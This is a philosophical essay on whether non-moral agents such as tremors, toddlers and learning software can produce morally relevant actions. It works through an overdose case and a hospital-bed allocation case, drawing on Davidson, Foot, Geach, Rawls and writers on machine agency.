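# Whether Non-Moral Agents Can Produce Morally Relevant Actions

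## The question and its terms

Ethics is mostly about moral agents, people who can tell right from wrong and answer for what they do. Earthquakes, toddlers, dogs and computer programs also change things for better or worse, but none of them is a moral agent in the ordinary sense. Can they do something morally relevant, or can they only be part of the cause when something good or bad happens? The question belongs to both ethics and the philosophy of action. The older arguments about it concern animals and young children, and philosophers have had much the same arguments about machines since at least the early 2000s.

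A single case brings out most of the difficulties. A hospital patient on a painkiller pump is due 10 mg. The pump gives him 100 mg and he dies. It could have happened in any of these ways:

- An earth tremor jolts the pump and the setting slips.
- A toddler visiting the ward presses the button.
- A controller, meaning a piece of software that learned its dosing from data, sets the dose at 100 mg.
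- A careless nurse types an extra zero.
- A murderous nurse types the same zero on purpose.

The man dies in all five versions. Most people will still want to say something different about each, but they will have trouble explaining the difference.

### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, whether or not it understands morality. The toddler is an agent, but the tremor isn't, because it has no goal. How much more acting requires is a separate dispute. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, mentions minimal views on which bacteria and simple programs that learn by trial and reward are agents. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, requires beliefs and desires that together produce the behaviour, as when someone who wants coffee and believes that the café down the street serves it walks there. The controller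 easily meets the looser standard. Whether it meets the stricter one depends on whether, for example, a stored estimate of the man's pain is a belief, which isn't obvious.

A moral agent is an agent that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Semler settles on roughly this definition after reviewing many alternatives. Some philosophers mean a being that others expect to meet the demands of morality, some mean one that acts competently in moral matters, and some mean one that is open to praise and blame. Brey (2014) finds three features in most definitions: a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to keep to moral standards; and it is responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* adds free choice, which requires at least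 that the agent itself directly causes its behaviour. For example, a nurse does not choose to hit a pump if a tremor throws her arm against it.

Both nurses in the list are moral agents. The murderous one is a bad moral agent, which is quite different from not being one.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, use "moral agent" much more broadly. Their moral agents need no free will, mental states or responsibility. A thing qualifies if it responds to its surroundings, can change state without a prompt, can change the rules by which it does so, and performs good or evil actions. A controller that kept learning while in use at the bedside would probably count. So Floridi and Sanders can call such a system a moral agent, and Semler can deny that a simple chatbot is one, without disagreeing about any fact.

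A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient if its pain is itself a reason not to kick it. If the only reason were that its owner would be upset, or (as Kant argued) that cruelty to animals might make people cruel to each other, the dog would not be a moral patient, however well people treated it. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that many non-utilitarian philosophers add that anyone who unjustifiably ignores a reason based on a being's own interests also wrongs that being, which was owed better treatment. The man on the pump is a moral patient as well as a medical one.

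A moral patient need not be a moral agent. On most views a dog is a moral patient, but hardly anyone would blame it for treading on a pump the way they would blame a nurse. Philosophers have traditionally treated moral agents as a subset of moral patients, so that anyone who can do wrong can also be wronged. Semler questions this view by arguing that a moral agent without phenomenal consciousness is possible. There would be nothing it is like to be this agent, yet it could still act for moral reasons. If patienthood requires consciousness, the agent would have duties to others, but nobody would have duties to it for its own sake. Semler acknowledges that no such agent exists and that her case for its possibility is partly speculative.

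The term "moral patient" can mislead because it has two senses. Tom Regan, the animal rights philosopher, uses it only for beings that are not also moral agents. In the passage of his that accompanies *Introduction to Part One*, infants and many animals are moral patients, but an ordinary adult is not. In the wider and more common sense, the careless nurse is both a moral agent and a moral patient.

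Some writers use "moral standing" to mean being a moral patient, and others use it to mean being a moral agent. Regan's preface, reproduced in the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), helps explain how the two got mixed up. He reads Kant as holding that only moral agents are ends in themselves, with an equal right to respect. On that view, moral agents are the only beings with the highest kind of patienthood, so one phrase can cover both. Regan thinks that animals and humans who lack moral agency can have the same equal right. Anyone who agrees with him, or wants to leave the question open, has to say which kind of standing they mean.

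### What "non-moral agent" can mean

A non-moral agent is an agent that isn't a moral agent. The term doesn't imply that the agent is wicked or harmful. People who use it may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the agent cannot bear responsibility. Nailer calls infants and chickens non-moral agents in roughly this sense, and contrasts them with rocks and molecules, which aren't agents at all. His first chapter opens with his elder daughter, who often asked why only she got in trouble when she and her baby sister did the same thing. He would answer "she's just a baby", which didn't satisfy either of them.

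They may mean that the agent has no moral concepts. Semler leaves toddlers out for this reason. Toddlers act, but they lack the concept of moral wrongness, which plausibly includes the ability to tell a moral rule from a mere convention. A lack of moral concepts is a good explanation for a lack of responsibility, but the two are not the same. Many philosophers think psychopaths are not fully responsible for what they do, but psychopaths may well understand moral concepts and apply them correctly. Semler also grants that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately and appropriately, but she doesn't infer that these systems possess the concepts, let alone that they are to blame for anything.

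Or they may mean that the agent's own interests don't count. That is a claim about patienthood, which people usually introduce with the phrase "moral standing". It has to be kept separate from the other meanings, because a toddler has no responsibility and (on Semler's view) no moral concepts, yet nobody concludes that its suffering is unimportant. Proof that the controller feels nothing would show that it has no welfare to protect, but if Semler is right, the proof would leave open whether a machine like it could act wrongly.

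### Four judgements on one death

A person asked what was wrong with the overdose might judge the outcome, the act, the motive or the responsibility. Judging the outcome means saying that what happened is good or bad, whoever or whatever caused it. Judging the act means saying that doing it was right, wrong, required or forbidden. Judging the motive means evaluating the reasons the agent acted on, and judging responsibility means saying that someone deserves praise or blame, or must answer for what happened.

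Psychologists have found a similar division useful. In *Moral Judgments*, a research review, Malle (2021) sorts people's moral judgements into evaluations (good, bad), norm judgements (permitted, forbidden), wrongness judgements and blame judgements. Norm and wrongness judgements both concern acts. Malle has no separate class for judgements of motives, though in his account motives affect whether people call an act wrong.

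| What caused the overdose | Outcome | Act | Motive | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremor | Bad | No act | No motive | None |
| Toddler | Bad | Not wrong (disputed) | Neither good nor bad | None (disputed for toddlers in general) |
| Controller | Bad | Disputed | Disputed | None (disputed for more capable systems) |
| Careless nurse | Bad | Wrong (disputed) | No ill will, perhaps too little care (disputed) | Blame (disputed) |
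| Murderous nurse | Bad | Wrong | Bad | Blame |

The tremor poses no special problem for evaluating the outcome because, as Malle notes, people can call nearly anything good or bad, including unintended outcomes. Which values make this death a bad outcome is a further question, but the answer won't depend on who or what moved the dial. The question has to be about the death and not the behaviour, because judgments of how bad a behaviour is can depend on who did it. Malle describes a study in which people rated the theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by a mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their ratings of how bad the behaviour was varied with how close the thief was to them, but their ratings of how morally wrong it was did not.

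The versions differ when we ask whether an act was wrong. Forbidding something supposes that somebody could refrain from it, so it makes no sense to forbid a tremor. Regan says that a toddler may cause acute suffering or even death and still not have done wrong, because only moral agents can do wrong. Someone who thinks results make acts right or wrong has no obvious reason to agree. They could say that pressing the button was wrong but that it would be absurd to blame the child. The same dispute applies to the controller, along with the earlier one about whether it acts at all.

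The case of the careless nurse is not straightforward. Malle reports that in a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English, exactly one referred to something arguably unintentional. By that standard, it is odd to call her slip morally wrong. But evidence about how people talk can't settle whether they'd be mistaken to apply the phrase to her. She also broke a rule she was perfectly able to follow, which was to read the display before starting the pump.

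Motives can vary independently of the act and its outcome. Nailer, following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, holds that a person deserves praise by doing the right thing for the reason that makes it right, so someone who gives to charity purely for the tax deduction does a good thing but deserves no praise. If the murderous nurse had misread the chart, and the man recovered because 100 mg was what he needed, her motive would be just as bad. Motive does sometimes affect how people judge the act. In Malle's example, a father hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot, and nobody calls this wrong once they know why he is doing it.

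The toddler presumably wanted to see the light come on. The controller was trained to raise or lower some quantity, and philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether that is a motive or only a convenient way of describing the machine.

"Responsibility" has so many meanings that, according to Malle, moral psychologists have almost given up the term. In the causal sense, the tremor is responsible for the death, but the sense that matters here is the one in which blame may follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response to the judgement that a person is morally responsible for something wrong or bad. Nailer lists six strengths of blame, from privately thinking worse of someone to punishment, and a reason for the mildest may not be enough to justify the harshest.

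The murderous nurse is a candidate for all six, while the toddler is normally considered a candidate for none. Nailer, however, tentatively argues that the most basic kind of moral agency appears at around 18 months, when children start to have desires about what goes on in other people's minds. Arpaly puts it later, at about the age when a child can correctly complain that something isn't fair. The disagreement probably doesn't matter for this toddler, who had no idea what the button did and so, on any view, bore the man no ill will.

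Whether the careless nurse deserves blame depends on what one thinks about ignorance. She believed she had typed 10. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes philosophers who treat ignorance as the lack of a true belief, and by that definition she was ignorant of what she was doing. If blame requires awareness, she is not to blame unless she knew at some earlier point that she was cutting corners. Arpaly's account is harsher because it allows blame for too little good will as well as for ill will. On this account, forgetting a promise can be a fault, and the nurse could be to blame because she might have checked the number again if she had cared enough about the man.

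### The ambiguity of "morally relevant action"

The claim that the controller performed a morally relevant action might mean that what it did led to something bad, which is true provided that controllers do things. It might instead mean that the controller did wrong, acted from a bad reason, or deserves blame. Establishing one of these claims doesn't establish the others. In the tremor case, for example, the bad outcome doesn't show that there was a wrong act. An act can also be wrong when nothing bad results. If the pump jams and the murderous nurse's dose never reaches the man, she has still done wrong, for the same reason as before, and is still to blame.

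On a weaker reading, an event is morally relevant if it bears on what somebody else ought to do. Regan, who denies that a toddler can do wrong, allows that moral agents may have to use force to stop such a being from causing harm. A nurse who sees a toddler reaching for the button has good reason to grab the child's hand. This standard is easy to meet, since even the first shake of a tremor is a reason to steady the pump.

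The question of whether non-moral agents can produce morally relevant actions therefore has an easy answer on two of the readings. Such agents can act in ways that lead to good and bad outcomes. They can't be to blame, almost by definition, since an agent that could bear blame would nearly be a moral agent. The serious disagreement is over the act and the motive, specifically whether something that cannot answer for what it does can still do wrong, and whether it can have a morally good or bad reason for doing it.

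## How values and procedures make an outcome morally relevant

In all five versions of the overdose, the man's death was a bad outcome. That judgment depends on valuing his life, but so few people dispute this value that it is easy to overlook. The role of values is easier to see in a smaller accident. If the tremor had cut his dose from 10 mg to 9 mg, a doctor who cared only about survival would say that nothing important had happened, and a doctor who cared about pain would disagree.

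An evaluative framework is a set of values and procedures that people use to judge outcomes or acts. "Pain is bad" is a value, and "Toss a coin when two patients have equal claims" is a procedure. Perhaps the simplest argument that non-moral agents, and even tremors, can produce something morally relevant has two premises. The first is that an outcome is morally relevant only relative to some framework. The second is that whatever caused the outcome need not have a framework of its own, because people can supply one. With some corrections, the argument more or less works, but only for outcomes.

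### What it means for relevance to depend on a framework

People who say that moral relevance depends on a framework may only mean that we need one to recognise what matters. Someone with no concept of consent could watch a surgeon operate on an unwilling patient and see nothing wrong. The onlooker would be missing something, because the patient has the same grounds for complaint even if nobody in the room can put them into words.

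Or they may mean that people with different moral theories attend to different features. *What Makes Actions Morally Good?* (Spielthenner, 2005) gives the example of a physician who tells a patient the truth about his incurable disease. A consequentialist judges this only by its consequences, while a deontologist may insist that telling the truth is right in itself. Both think the conversation is morally relevant, but they disagree about why. Their disagreement doesn't show that both are wrong.

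The controversial claim is that nothing matters apart from some framework. Moral realists disagree. They think some outcomes matter whatever anyone believes, and that a framework is an attempt to identify which ones and can be mistaken. On their view, if deer are moral patients, a landslide that crushed a herd before people existed was bad even then. Philosophers call this kind of harm natural evil.

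The philosopher Philippa Foot spent much of her career on the realist side of this dispute. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she traces her interest to the news of the concentration camps in 1945. The leading theories of the day treated a moral judgement as the expression of an attitude. She thought that if they were right, telling a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong" would have no substance, and the two sides would be at a stand-off. The usual argument against her is that people never stop disagreeing about morality, whereas users of a good scientific method eventually converge. Sprigge (1987) points out that some philosophers doubt whether even factual inquiry would converge, so a lack of convergence may not set morality apart.

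Constructivists think that people make morality, but can't make it however they like. On John Rawls's version, the correct principles of justice are the ones people would choose if they didn't know what place in society they would have. What matters then depends on a procedure for choosing principles rather than on any actual person's opinion. Many philosophers hold a mixture of views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), Foot thought that an idealised contract determines part of morality, the system of rights and duties, and she had some sympathy for what Rawls was attempting.

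A relativist says that an outcome matters by the standards of a particular society or person, and that no set of standards is correct for everyone. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, is somewhere between the relativist and the constructivist. She thinks societies build their ethical systems much as they build their other artefacts, and she compares asking what really matters to asking what happened before time. But she also thinks the systems they build should be coherent and disturb existing norms as little as possible. Foot accepted some relativism. She told Voorhoeve that what counts as a virtue can change with people's way of life, much as urban foxes need speed less than other foxes do. She didn't think it could change very much, because people everywhere need courage, and no society could get by if its members were free to kill each other and take each other's tools.

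The death of the man on the pump is bad on a realist view because it is bad for him, on a constructivist view because no one would agree to principles that ignored it, and on a relativist view by the standards of nearly every society with hospitals. None of these reasons depends on the values of whatever killed him.

### One bed and two patients

People's frameworks matter much more when somebody has to lose. Suppose a hospital has one free bed and two patients who will die without it. Patient A is 60 and would gain 10 more years, while patient B is 20 and would gain 8.

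Someone who wants the largest total benefit will give the bed to A, because 10 is more than 8. An act-utilitarian would do the same if years of life were all that counted. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart roughly defines act-utilitarianism as the view that the rightness of an action depends only on the total goodness or badness of its consequences.

Someone else may think that a benefit counts for more when it goes to a person who is worse off. B is worse off in that he has had far less life. If each of his years gets a weight of 1.5, his 8 years count as 12, which is more than A's 10. This method favours B only if the weight is above 1.25, and the medical facts don't determine which weight to use or what "worse off" means. If it means being in more pain this week, we can't tell from the example which patient is worse off.

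A third person may say that the fair choice is to draw lots, because both patients need the bed to stay alive and 8 years is close enough to 10. An even draw saves 9 years on average, one fewer than giving the bed to A. Someone who favours the draw thinks fairness is worth losing that year, but would probably not think it worth the loss if B stood to gain only 8 days.

Now suppose the hospital leaves the decision to software rather than to any of these people. The software gives the bed to the patient whose name comes first in the alphabet, so A gets it.

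| What the person judging cares about | Complaint about the result | Complaint about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | None | It will often pick the wrong patient |
| Extra weight for the worse off | B should have had the bed | It will often pick the wrong patient |
| An even chance for each | None, since A might have won a draw | B never had a chance |
| Whether the decider considered both patients | None | It ignored everything about them but their names |

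Only the person who gives extra weight to the worse off thinks the wrong patient got the bed. Everyone dislikes the alphabetical rule, but for different reasons. If the hospital used it on a hundred pairs of patients just like these, and their names were unrelated to how much they would gain, it would pick the patient who would gain 10 years about half the time. It would therefore save about 900 years when it could have saved 1,000. Tossing a coin would also save about 900, so someone who cares only about total benefit would think the two methods equally bad. Someone who cares about fairness would prefer the coin, because it gives a patient called Young the same chance as the other patient.

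In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls distinguishes perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. Procedural justice is perfect when we have an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. His example is dividing a cake equally by having the person who cuts it take the last slice. Procedural justice is imperfect when we have such a standard but no procedure guarantees the right result. A criminal trial, for example, should convict all and only the guilty, but sometimes fails to. Procedural justice is pure when there is no independent standard, and the result is fair because people followed a fair procedure. The standard example is gambling, where the players have no complaint about who won if the bets were fair and nobody cheated.

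If the figures of 10 and 8 years were certain, comparing them would be a perfect procedure for finding the larger benefit. Doctors' forecasts are often wrong, so it is an imperfect one. The draw is usually an attempt at pure procedural justice, in which there is no fact about which patient ought to have the bed until the draw makes it the winner. Rawls adds that in such cases people must actually carry out the procedure, so the hospital can't skip the draw and defend giving A the bed on the grounds that he would have had an even chance of winning.

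If procedures matter morally, it is hard to judge an outcome regardless of what caused it. Suppose two hospitals each have one bed for two patients, A and B. One hospital draws lots and the other goes by alphabetical order, and in both, A gets the bed and B dies. Someone who believes the bed should be assigned by lot thinks something went wrong only in the second hospital, although B died in both. So either they are not judging the outcome, or the outcome includes how it came about.

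Some consequentialists count how a result came about as part of the outcome. The standard objection to their view is that it seems to permit a surgeon to kill one patient and use his organs to save five. In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz describes philosophers who reply that this is wrong because it is not for the best, since a killing is worse than letting someone die. By the same method, one could say that a bed awarded by alphabet is a worse outcome than the same bed awarded by lot. Muñoz objects that this reply gives up what made consequentialism compelling, its focus on outcomes regardless of the difference between killing and letting die. He seems to be right, because if "outcome" covers everything about how a result came about, the claim that only outcomes matter excludes hardly anything.

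The wider sense of "outcome" causes no problems, though, when we judge machines and tremors. B can complain that he never had a chance without assuming that the software bore him any ill will.

### The argument and its missing premise

The argument mentioned at the start of this section runs as follows:

1. The framework that someone applies to an outcome settles whether it is morally relevant.
2. The people who judge the outcome or have to live with it can hold that framework. The source of the outcome need not.
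3. So a source with no values can produce morally relevant outcomes.

A moral realist doesn't need the first step. If the man's death matters regardless of what anyone thinks, it matters even when a tremor causes it, and the conclusion follows. The argument is for people who think moral relevance comes from frameworks, and who therefore worry that it might have to come from the framework of whoever or whatever caused the death.

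*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) gives each agent a value profile, which lists the weight the agent puts on each value. The agent also scores each possible fact about the world on each value. A fact is acceptable if its score on every value is at least as high as the agent's weight for that value. The agent then acts to make acceptable facts true and get rid of unacceptable ones. In the paper's example, someone who puts little weight on taste will drink any coffee they are served, while someone who puts a high weight on it will send a bad cup back.

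In this model, the one who acts also has the values, but the test for whether a fact is acceptable doesn't depend on that assumption. The test needs a profile and a set of scores, and the person drinking the coffee can supply both, so the coffee is just as bad if it came from a vending machine. Likewise, the man's family can find his death unacceptable by their own values, whether or not the pump has values.

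The argument still has a gap, because its first two steps don't rule out a framework on which only deliberate harm matters morally. On that framework, a death from a tremor is sad but not morally relevant. The conclusion follows only if someone can reasonably hold a framework that counts results whatever caused them. People who care about total benefit and people who care about the worse off both hold such frameworks, and neither group seems unreasonable in doing so.

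A more serious problem is that the first step doesn't limit which frameworks count. If any framework can make an outcome morally relevant, then every outcome is morally relevant, because someone can always invent a framework that makes it so. In an example of Foot's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man claims that it is a duty to clasp one's hands three times in an hour, and praises people who do it. Foot denies that this is a moral judgement unless the man can connect the clasping with some human good or harm. Without such a limit, a tremor that pushed a sleeping man's hands together three times would have produced a morally good outcome, and the argument's conclusion would be true but worthless.

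So the first step should say that an outcome is morally relevant if it matters under a framework connected with somebody's good or harm. Foot wrote about human good and harm, and anyone who thinks dogs are moral patients will want to include dogs' good and harm too.

### Whether an outcome can be good or bad at all

Some philosophers think the first step makes a deeper mistake by assuming that outcomes are the kind of thing that can be good or bad. In *Good and Evil*, Geach points out that to call something a red book is to say that it is a book and that it is red. "Big flea" can't be split this way. A flea is an animal, so a big flea would then be a big animal. Geach calls words like "big" attributive, and argues that "good" and "bad" are always attributive too. If I can see that a distant object is red, and my colour-blind friend with better eyesight can see that it is a car, together we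 know that it is a red car. We couldn't find out in this way that it was a good car, because nobody can see that it is good without knowing what it is.

On Geach's view, a thing can only be good as a thing of some kind, and the noun for that kind has to supply the standard. "Car" does this but "event" doesn't, so Geach concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether an event was good or bad. Caesar's murder, for example, was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. Judith Jarvis Thomson later defended a similar view, that whatever is good is good in some particular way, such as good for someone or good at something. A consequentialist might reply that "state of affairs" or "outcome" does supply a standard, but Almotahari and Hosein, following Geach and Thomson, argue that this doesn't avoid the problem so easily.

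This matters because consequentialism, as Hurley describes it in *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle*, ranks states of affairs as better or worse and uses the ranking to decide which actions are right. If the ranking is meaningless, the theory is meaningless too.

Foot's *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* takes a more moderate position. Scheffler (1985) quotes and compares its two versions, both from the 1980s, in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*. Foot accepts that some states of affairs are better than others, but thinks this idea gets its meaning from benevolence. A benevolent person who could rescue either a large group or a small one would think it better to save the large one. But justice limits benevolence. When justice forbids an act, Foot says, we can't ask whether the act and its results would make a better state of affairs than the alternative. Consequentialists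 think that question has an answer, but Foot suggests, in a passage printed just before *Killing and Letting Die*, that it has none.

Scheffler doesn't accept that the consequentialist's question about which outcome would be best is meaningless. People who aren't consequentialists say things like "violating her rights would produce better results on the whole", and we understand them. That thought is often what creates a moral dilemma. He also asks why, if the question is meaningless, it bothers so many people who reject consequentialism, including Foot. These are good objections, and the first is especially hard to answer. The hospital's staff could agree that it would be unjust to take the bed away from A halfway through his treatment, and still wonder whether doing so would be for the best.

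But Foot's view is less of a threat to the argument about tremors and pumps than it first appears. She refuses to compare total outcomes only where someone does something that justice forbids, and a tremor can't be unjust. If a tremor killed one man and saved five others, Foot seems to leave a benevolent onlooker free to think that this was better than if it had killed the five and saved the one. If a nurse killed the man to save the five, Foot would refuse to make the comparison. Oddly, then, we can say more about the total outcome when nobody is to blame for it.

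Geach's objection goes further, but he also supplies most of the answer to it. He says that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism. Likewise, the overdose was a bad thing to happen to the man on the pump. Someone who thinks that harm to a person matters morally can call the overdose morally relevant without claiming that the world as a whole became worse.

For harm to be morally relevant, it has to fall on a moral patient, a being whose interests count. A drought is bad for weeds, but that doesn't make it morally relevant. With this requirement, the argument no longer needs to assume that states of affairs can be good or bad, because harm to a moral patient is morally relevant even when its source has no values.

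With this repair, we can say that the result in the case of the bed was good for A and bad for B, but not yet that it was good or bad overall. To say that, we have to compare one man's 10 years with the other man's 8, and we can't do that using only "good for A" and "bad for B". Some philosophers accept this limitation because they don't believe that benefits to different people add up. Foot disagrees. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she considers a drug in short supply, where one patient needs five times as much as each of five others, and thinks it can be right to let him die and save the five.

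The repair also doesn't cover outcomes that harm no one. Bryson mentions that some cultures already treat particular books and flags as moral patients. Suppose lightning burns such a flag in an empty building and nobody ever finds out. The narrower argument implies that nothing morally relevant has happened, which would greatly surprise the people of that culture.

### Frameworks that judge how a decision was made

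The second step of the argument is that the source of an outcome need not hold the framework. This has some plausibility even when the source is a person. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, Foot observes that when we tell a man what he morally should do, we don't have to take it back if we learn that doing it would serve none of his interests or desires. Etiquette is similar, since people who don't care about manners can still be rude. However, the man in her example could presumably understand the rule if he tried, which a tremor can't. And Gilbert Harman disputes the point for agents who do not share our reasons at all.

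The main difficulty with the second step is that some people judge how the agent deliberated. In Spielthenner's example of the truthful physician, the consequentialist and the deontologist will agree that what the physician did was morally bad if he wanted to make his patient despair, and morally good if he wanted to give the patient time to prepare his family. Spielthenner argues that moral goodness in this sense depends entirely on the agent's personality, which includes motives, character, emotions and habits.

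By this standard the software's choice of A was neither good nor bad. Its lack of concern for B doesn't seem to make the choice bad, because a lack of concern seems to count only against something that could have had it. Nobody holds the tremor's lack of concern for its victim against it. Spielthenner does think that a missing motive can make an action bad. Most thieves bear their victims no malice, and what is wrong with them is that the harm they do doesn't deter them. But he also says, in his remarks on mental disorder, that when a person's compulsion is severe enough, it may be inappropriate to judge their behaviour morally at all, which fits the idea that a missing motive counts only against those who could have had it.

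This doesn't refute the second step, because the onlookers still hold the framework, but it does show that some frameworks don't apply to a source with no motives. Bryson's definition of a moral action also excludes some sources. She requires that the agent has more than one option, that its society considers at least one of them more beneficial than the others, and that the agent can recognise which one its society approves of and act on that. She gives yeast as an example of something that doesn't qualify. Some strains release digestive enzymes to their own disadvantage and so feed all the yeast nearby, which meets a common definition of altruism, but their genes determine this behaviour and they have no choice. The nearby yeast are still fed, so someone can accept both Bryson's definition and the argument's conclusion, provided the conclusion is about outcomes and not about moral actions.

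A stronger objection is that motives are the basis of all moral judgement, and that outcomes matter only through them. Foot names Rosalind Hursthouse, Christine Swanton and Michael Slote as philosophers who put dispositions and motives first, while she herself puts what is done first. But even someone who puts motives first will presumably count benevolence among the good ones, and a benevolent person would care whether the man on the pump lived or died.

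A machine can produce a fair result even if fairness is a way of treating people. People use coins and dice because these have no preference about who wins. A machine that prints numbered tickets can also run a queue, though the result may still be unfair if B's ambulance had three times as far to travel.

Even an arbitrary rule can sometimes be fair. Suppose the software had given the bed to the patient whose record number ended in the higher digit. That digit has as little to do with medicine as the alphabet does. But if the digits are as good as random, and nobody can choose their own or look them up in advance, then B had the same chance as A. B then loses most of his complaint, even though the software is no more able to think than before.

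A fair draw seems to require that somebody chose it as a way of deciding. Suppose a hospital can admit only one of two patients, A and B. A tremor shakes their files off a desk, and a clerk admits A because A's file lands on top. Each patient had a roughly even chance, but nobody had chosen to decide by how the files fell, so B could reasonably say that he was unlucky and that no one gave him a fair draw. If the hospital had announced that morning that it would admit the patient whose file was on top after the next tremor, B would have lost a lottery.

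## When a system's behaviour counts as an action

A flood that drowns a village has morally relevant effects, but like the tremor, it doesn't act, so it can't have acted wrongly or from a bad motive. Judging the pump controller's action, or its reason for acting, therefore requires knowing whether it acted at all.

Engineers call many programs "agents", but that doesn't settle whether the programs' behaviour counts as action. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, observes that AI researchers often use the word without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. Wong (2025) complains that scholars offer ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but simply assume that these systems can act.

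### The standard theory

The standard theory of action owes most to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who set it out in the 1960s. Under this theory, an event is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. Davidson called these states a "primary reason", which consists of an attitude in favour of actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. In Nailer's example, someone who walks to a café for coffee has a primary reason. Later versions of the theory usually add an intention.

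The words "in the right way" exclude cases like Davidson's climber. He wants to get rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. Similarly, if the murderous nurse's plan had made her so nervous that her hand jerked and hit the zero key, the plan would have caused the keystroke, but she wouldn't have pressed the key on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to define the right way.

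Davidson also thought that a single action can have many descriptions, and that the agent needs to have intended it under at least one of them. A man flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, which is intentional under the first description but not the second.

This makes the toddler's case fairly easy. He wants the light to come on and expects the button to do it, so he presses the button intentionally. Pressing it gives the man 100 mg, so giving the dose is also something the toddler does, although he has no idea he is doing it. If he had tripped and fallen against the pump, the man would have died without the toddler performing any action. The careless nurse is like the toddler who presses the button, because she started the pump on purpose and by doing so gave an overdose she never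 intended.

On the standard theory, whether a machine's behaviour counts as an action depends on whether the machine has the right mental states. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes the fact that artificial systems are not known to have them as a sign that they lack genuine agency. But a system that is not known to have beliefs may still have them, and Semler reviews several leading theories that allow that machines could have beliefs. Representationalists require an internal representation of what the believer believes. Functionalists require a state with the right causal links to the senses, other mental states and behaviour. Interpretationists require only the right patterns of behaviour. None of these theories requires that believing feel like anything. Semler's example is Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country and packs her passport for Zurich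 without thinking about it. The popular Humean account of desire is similar, since it defines a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions that we can avoid the question by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. We describe a system as having beliefs and intentions because this captures its behaviour precisely, without claiming anything more about its mind. That may be all an engineer needs, but Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, asks whether a computer's reasons are really its own.

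### Bacteria and learning programs

Some philosophers think the standard theory describes only a sophisticated kind of action. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) defend a minimal account with three conditions. An agent must maintain itself as distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by some norm, so that things can go well or badly by its own standard. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three. It meets the third because it may starve if it swims the wrong way.

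Patrick Butlin (2023) counts even simple reinforcement-learning programs as agents. Such a program tries something, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that earned high rewards more likely. Its behaviour has a goal, as the bacterium's does. But the bacterium's goal is to stay alive, whereas the program keeps running even if its rewards are low. Someone who thinks agency requires self-maintenance will therefore count the bacterium as an agent but not the program.

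Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing the world, pursuing goals, expecting better or worse results from different behaviours, choosing between them, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva can't plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the map of a room and switch itself on when the floor gets dusty. Both differ from a grain of sand that a current carries along the same path, because the best explanation of their movements involves a task. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is.

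This seems sensible as a description of the natural and artificial worlds. It leaves open how much agency something needs before its behaviour can be right or wrong, though a vacuum cleaner presumably doesn't have enough.

### Borrowed goals

A common argument that computers don't act is that their goals come from their makers. The controller tries to lower the man's pain score because engineers trained it to. It didn't choose that goal and couldn't have replaced it. Powers imagines people similarly defending a computer that has killed someone by saying that its states were merely a function of its program and that it couldn't have done otherwise.

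If the objection is only about where the controller's goal came from, it would also rule out clear cases of action. A nurse who gives 10 mg because the doctor ordered it is acting, though the goal was the doctor's. The toddler is acting too, despite never having chosen to like lights. But the nurse accepted the order and could have refused it, and the objector will say that nothing in the controller corresponds to accepting a goal.

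Powers replies by distinguishing external from internal intentional states. "Intentional" here means "about something", not "done on purpose". A map is about a coastline, and a shovel handle is, in a loose sense, about the human hand, since its designer shaped it to fit one. Their intentional states are external because they are about these things only because people made them that way. An internal state is also about something, but it belongs to the system and causes its behaviour. Powers has no doubt that early computers had only external states, like a warning on a screen, but he thinks later ones could have internal states as well.

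Powers borrows an example from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. A self-driving vehicle creates symbols for features of the landscape and uses them to steer. Its programmers may have written the rules for making the symbols, but they never saw the bend the vehicle is now steering round. Powers thinks we would be tempted to call a computer an agent if symbolic states like these caused it to kill somebody during normal operation, but not if a bug or a power surge caused the death.

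Powers points out that nobody will find a reason by looking at neurons, which weakens the possible objection that nobody will find one by looking at circuits. If scientists explained a man's odd behaviour by scanning his brain, they would leave out his reasons, which he would give in terms of what he believed, wanted and planned.

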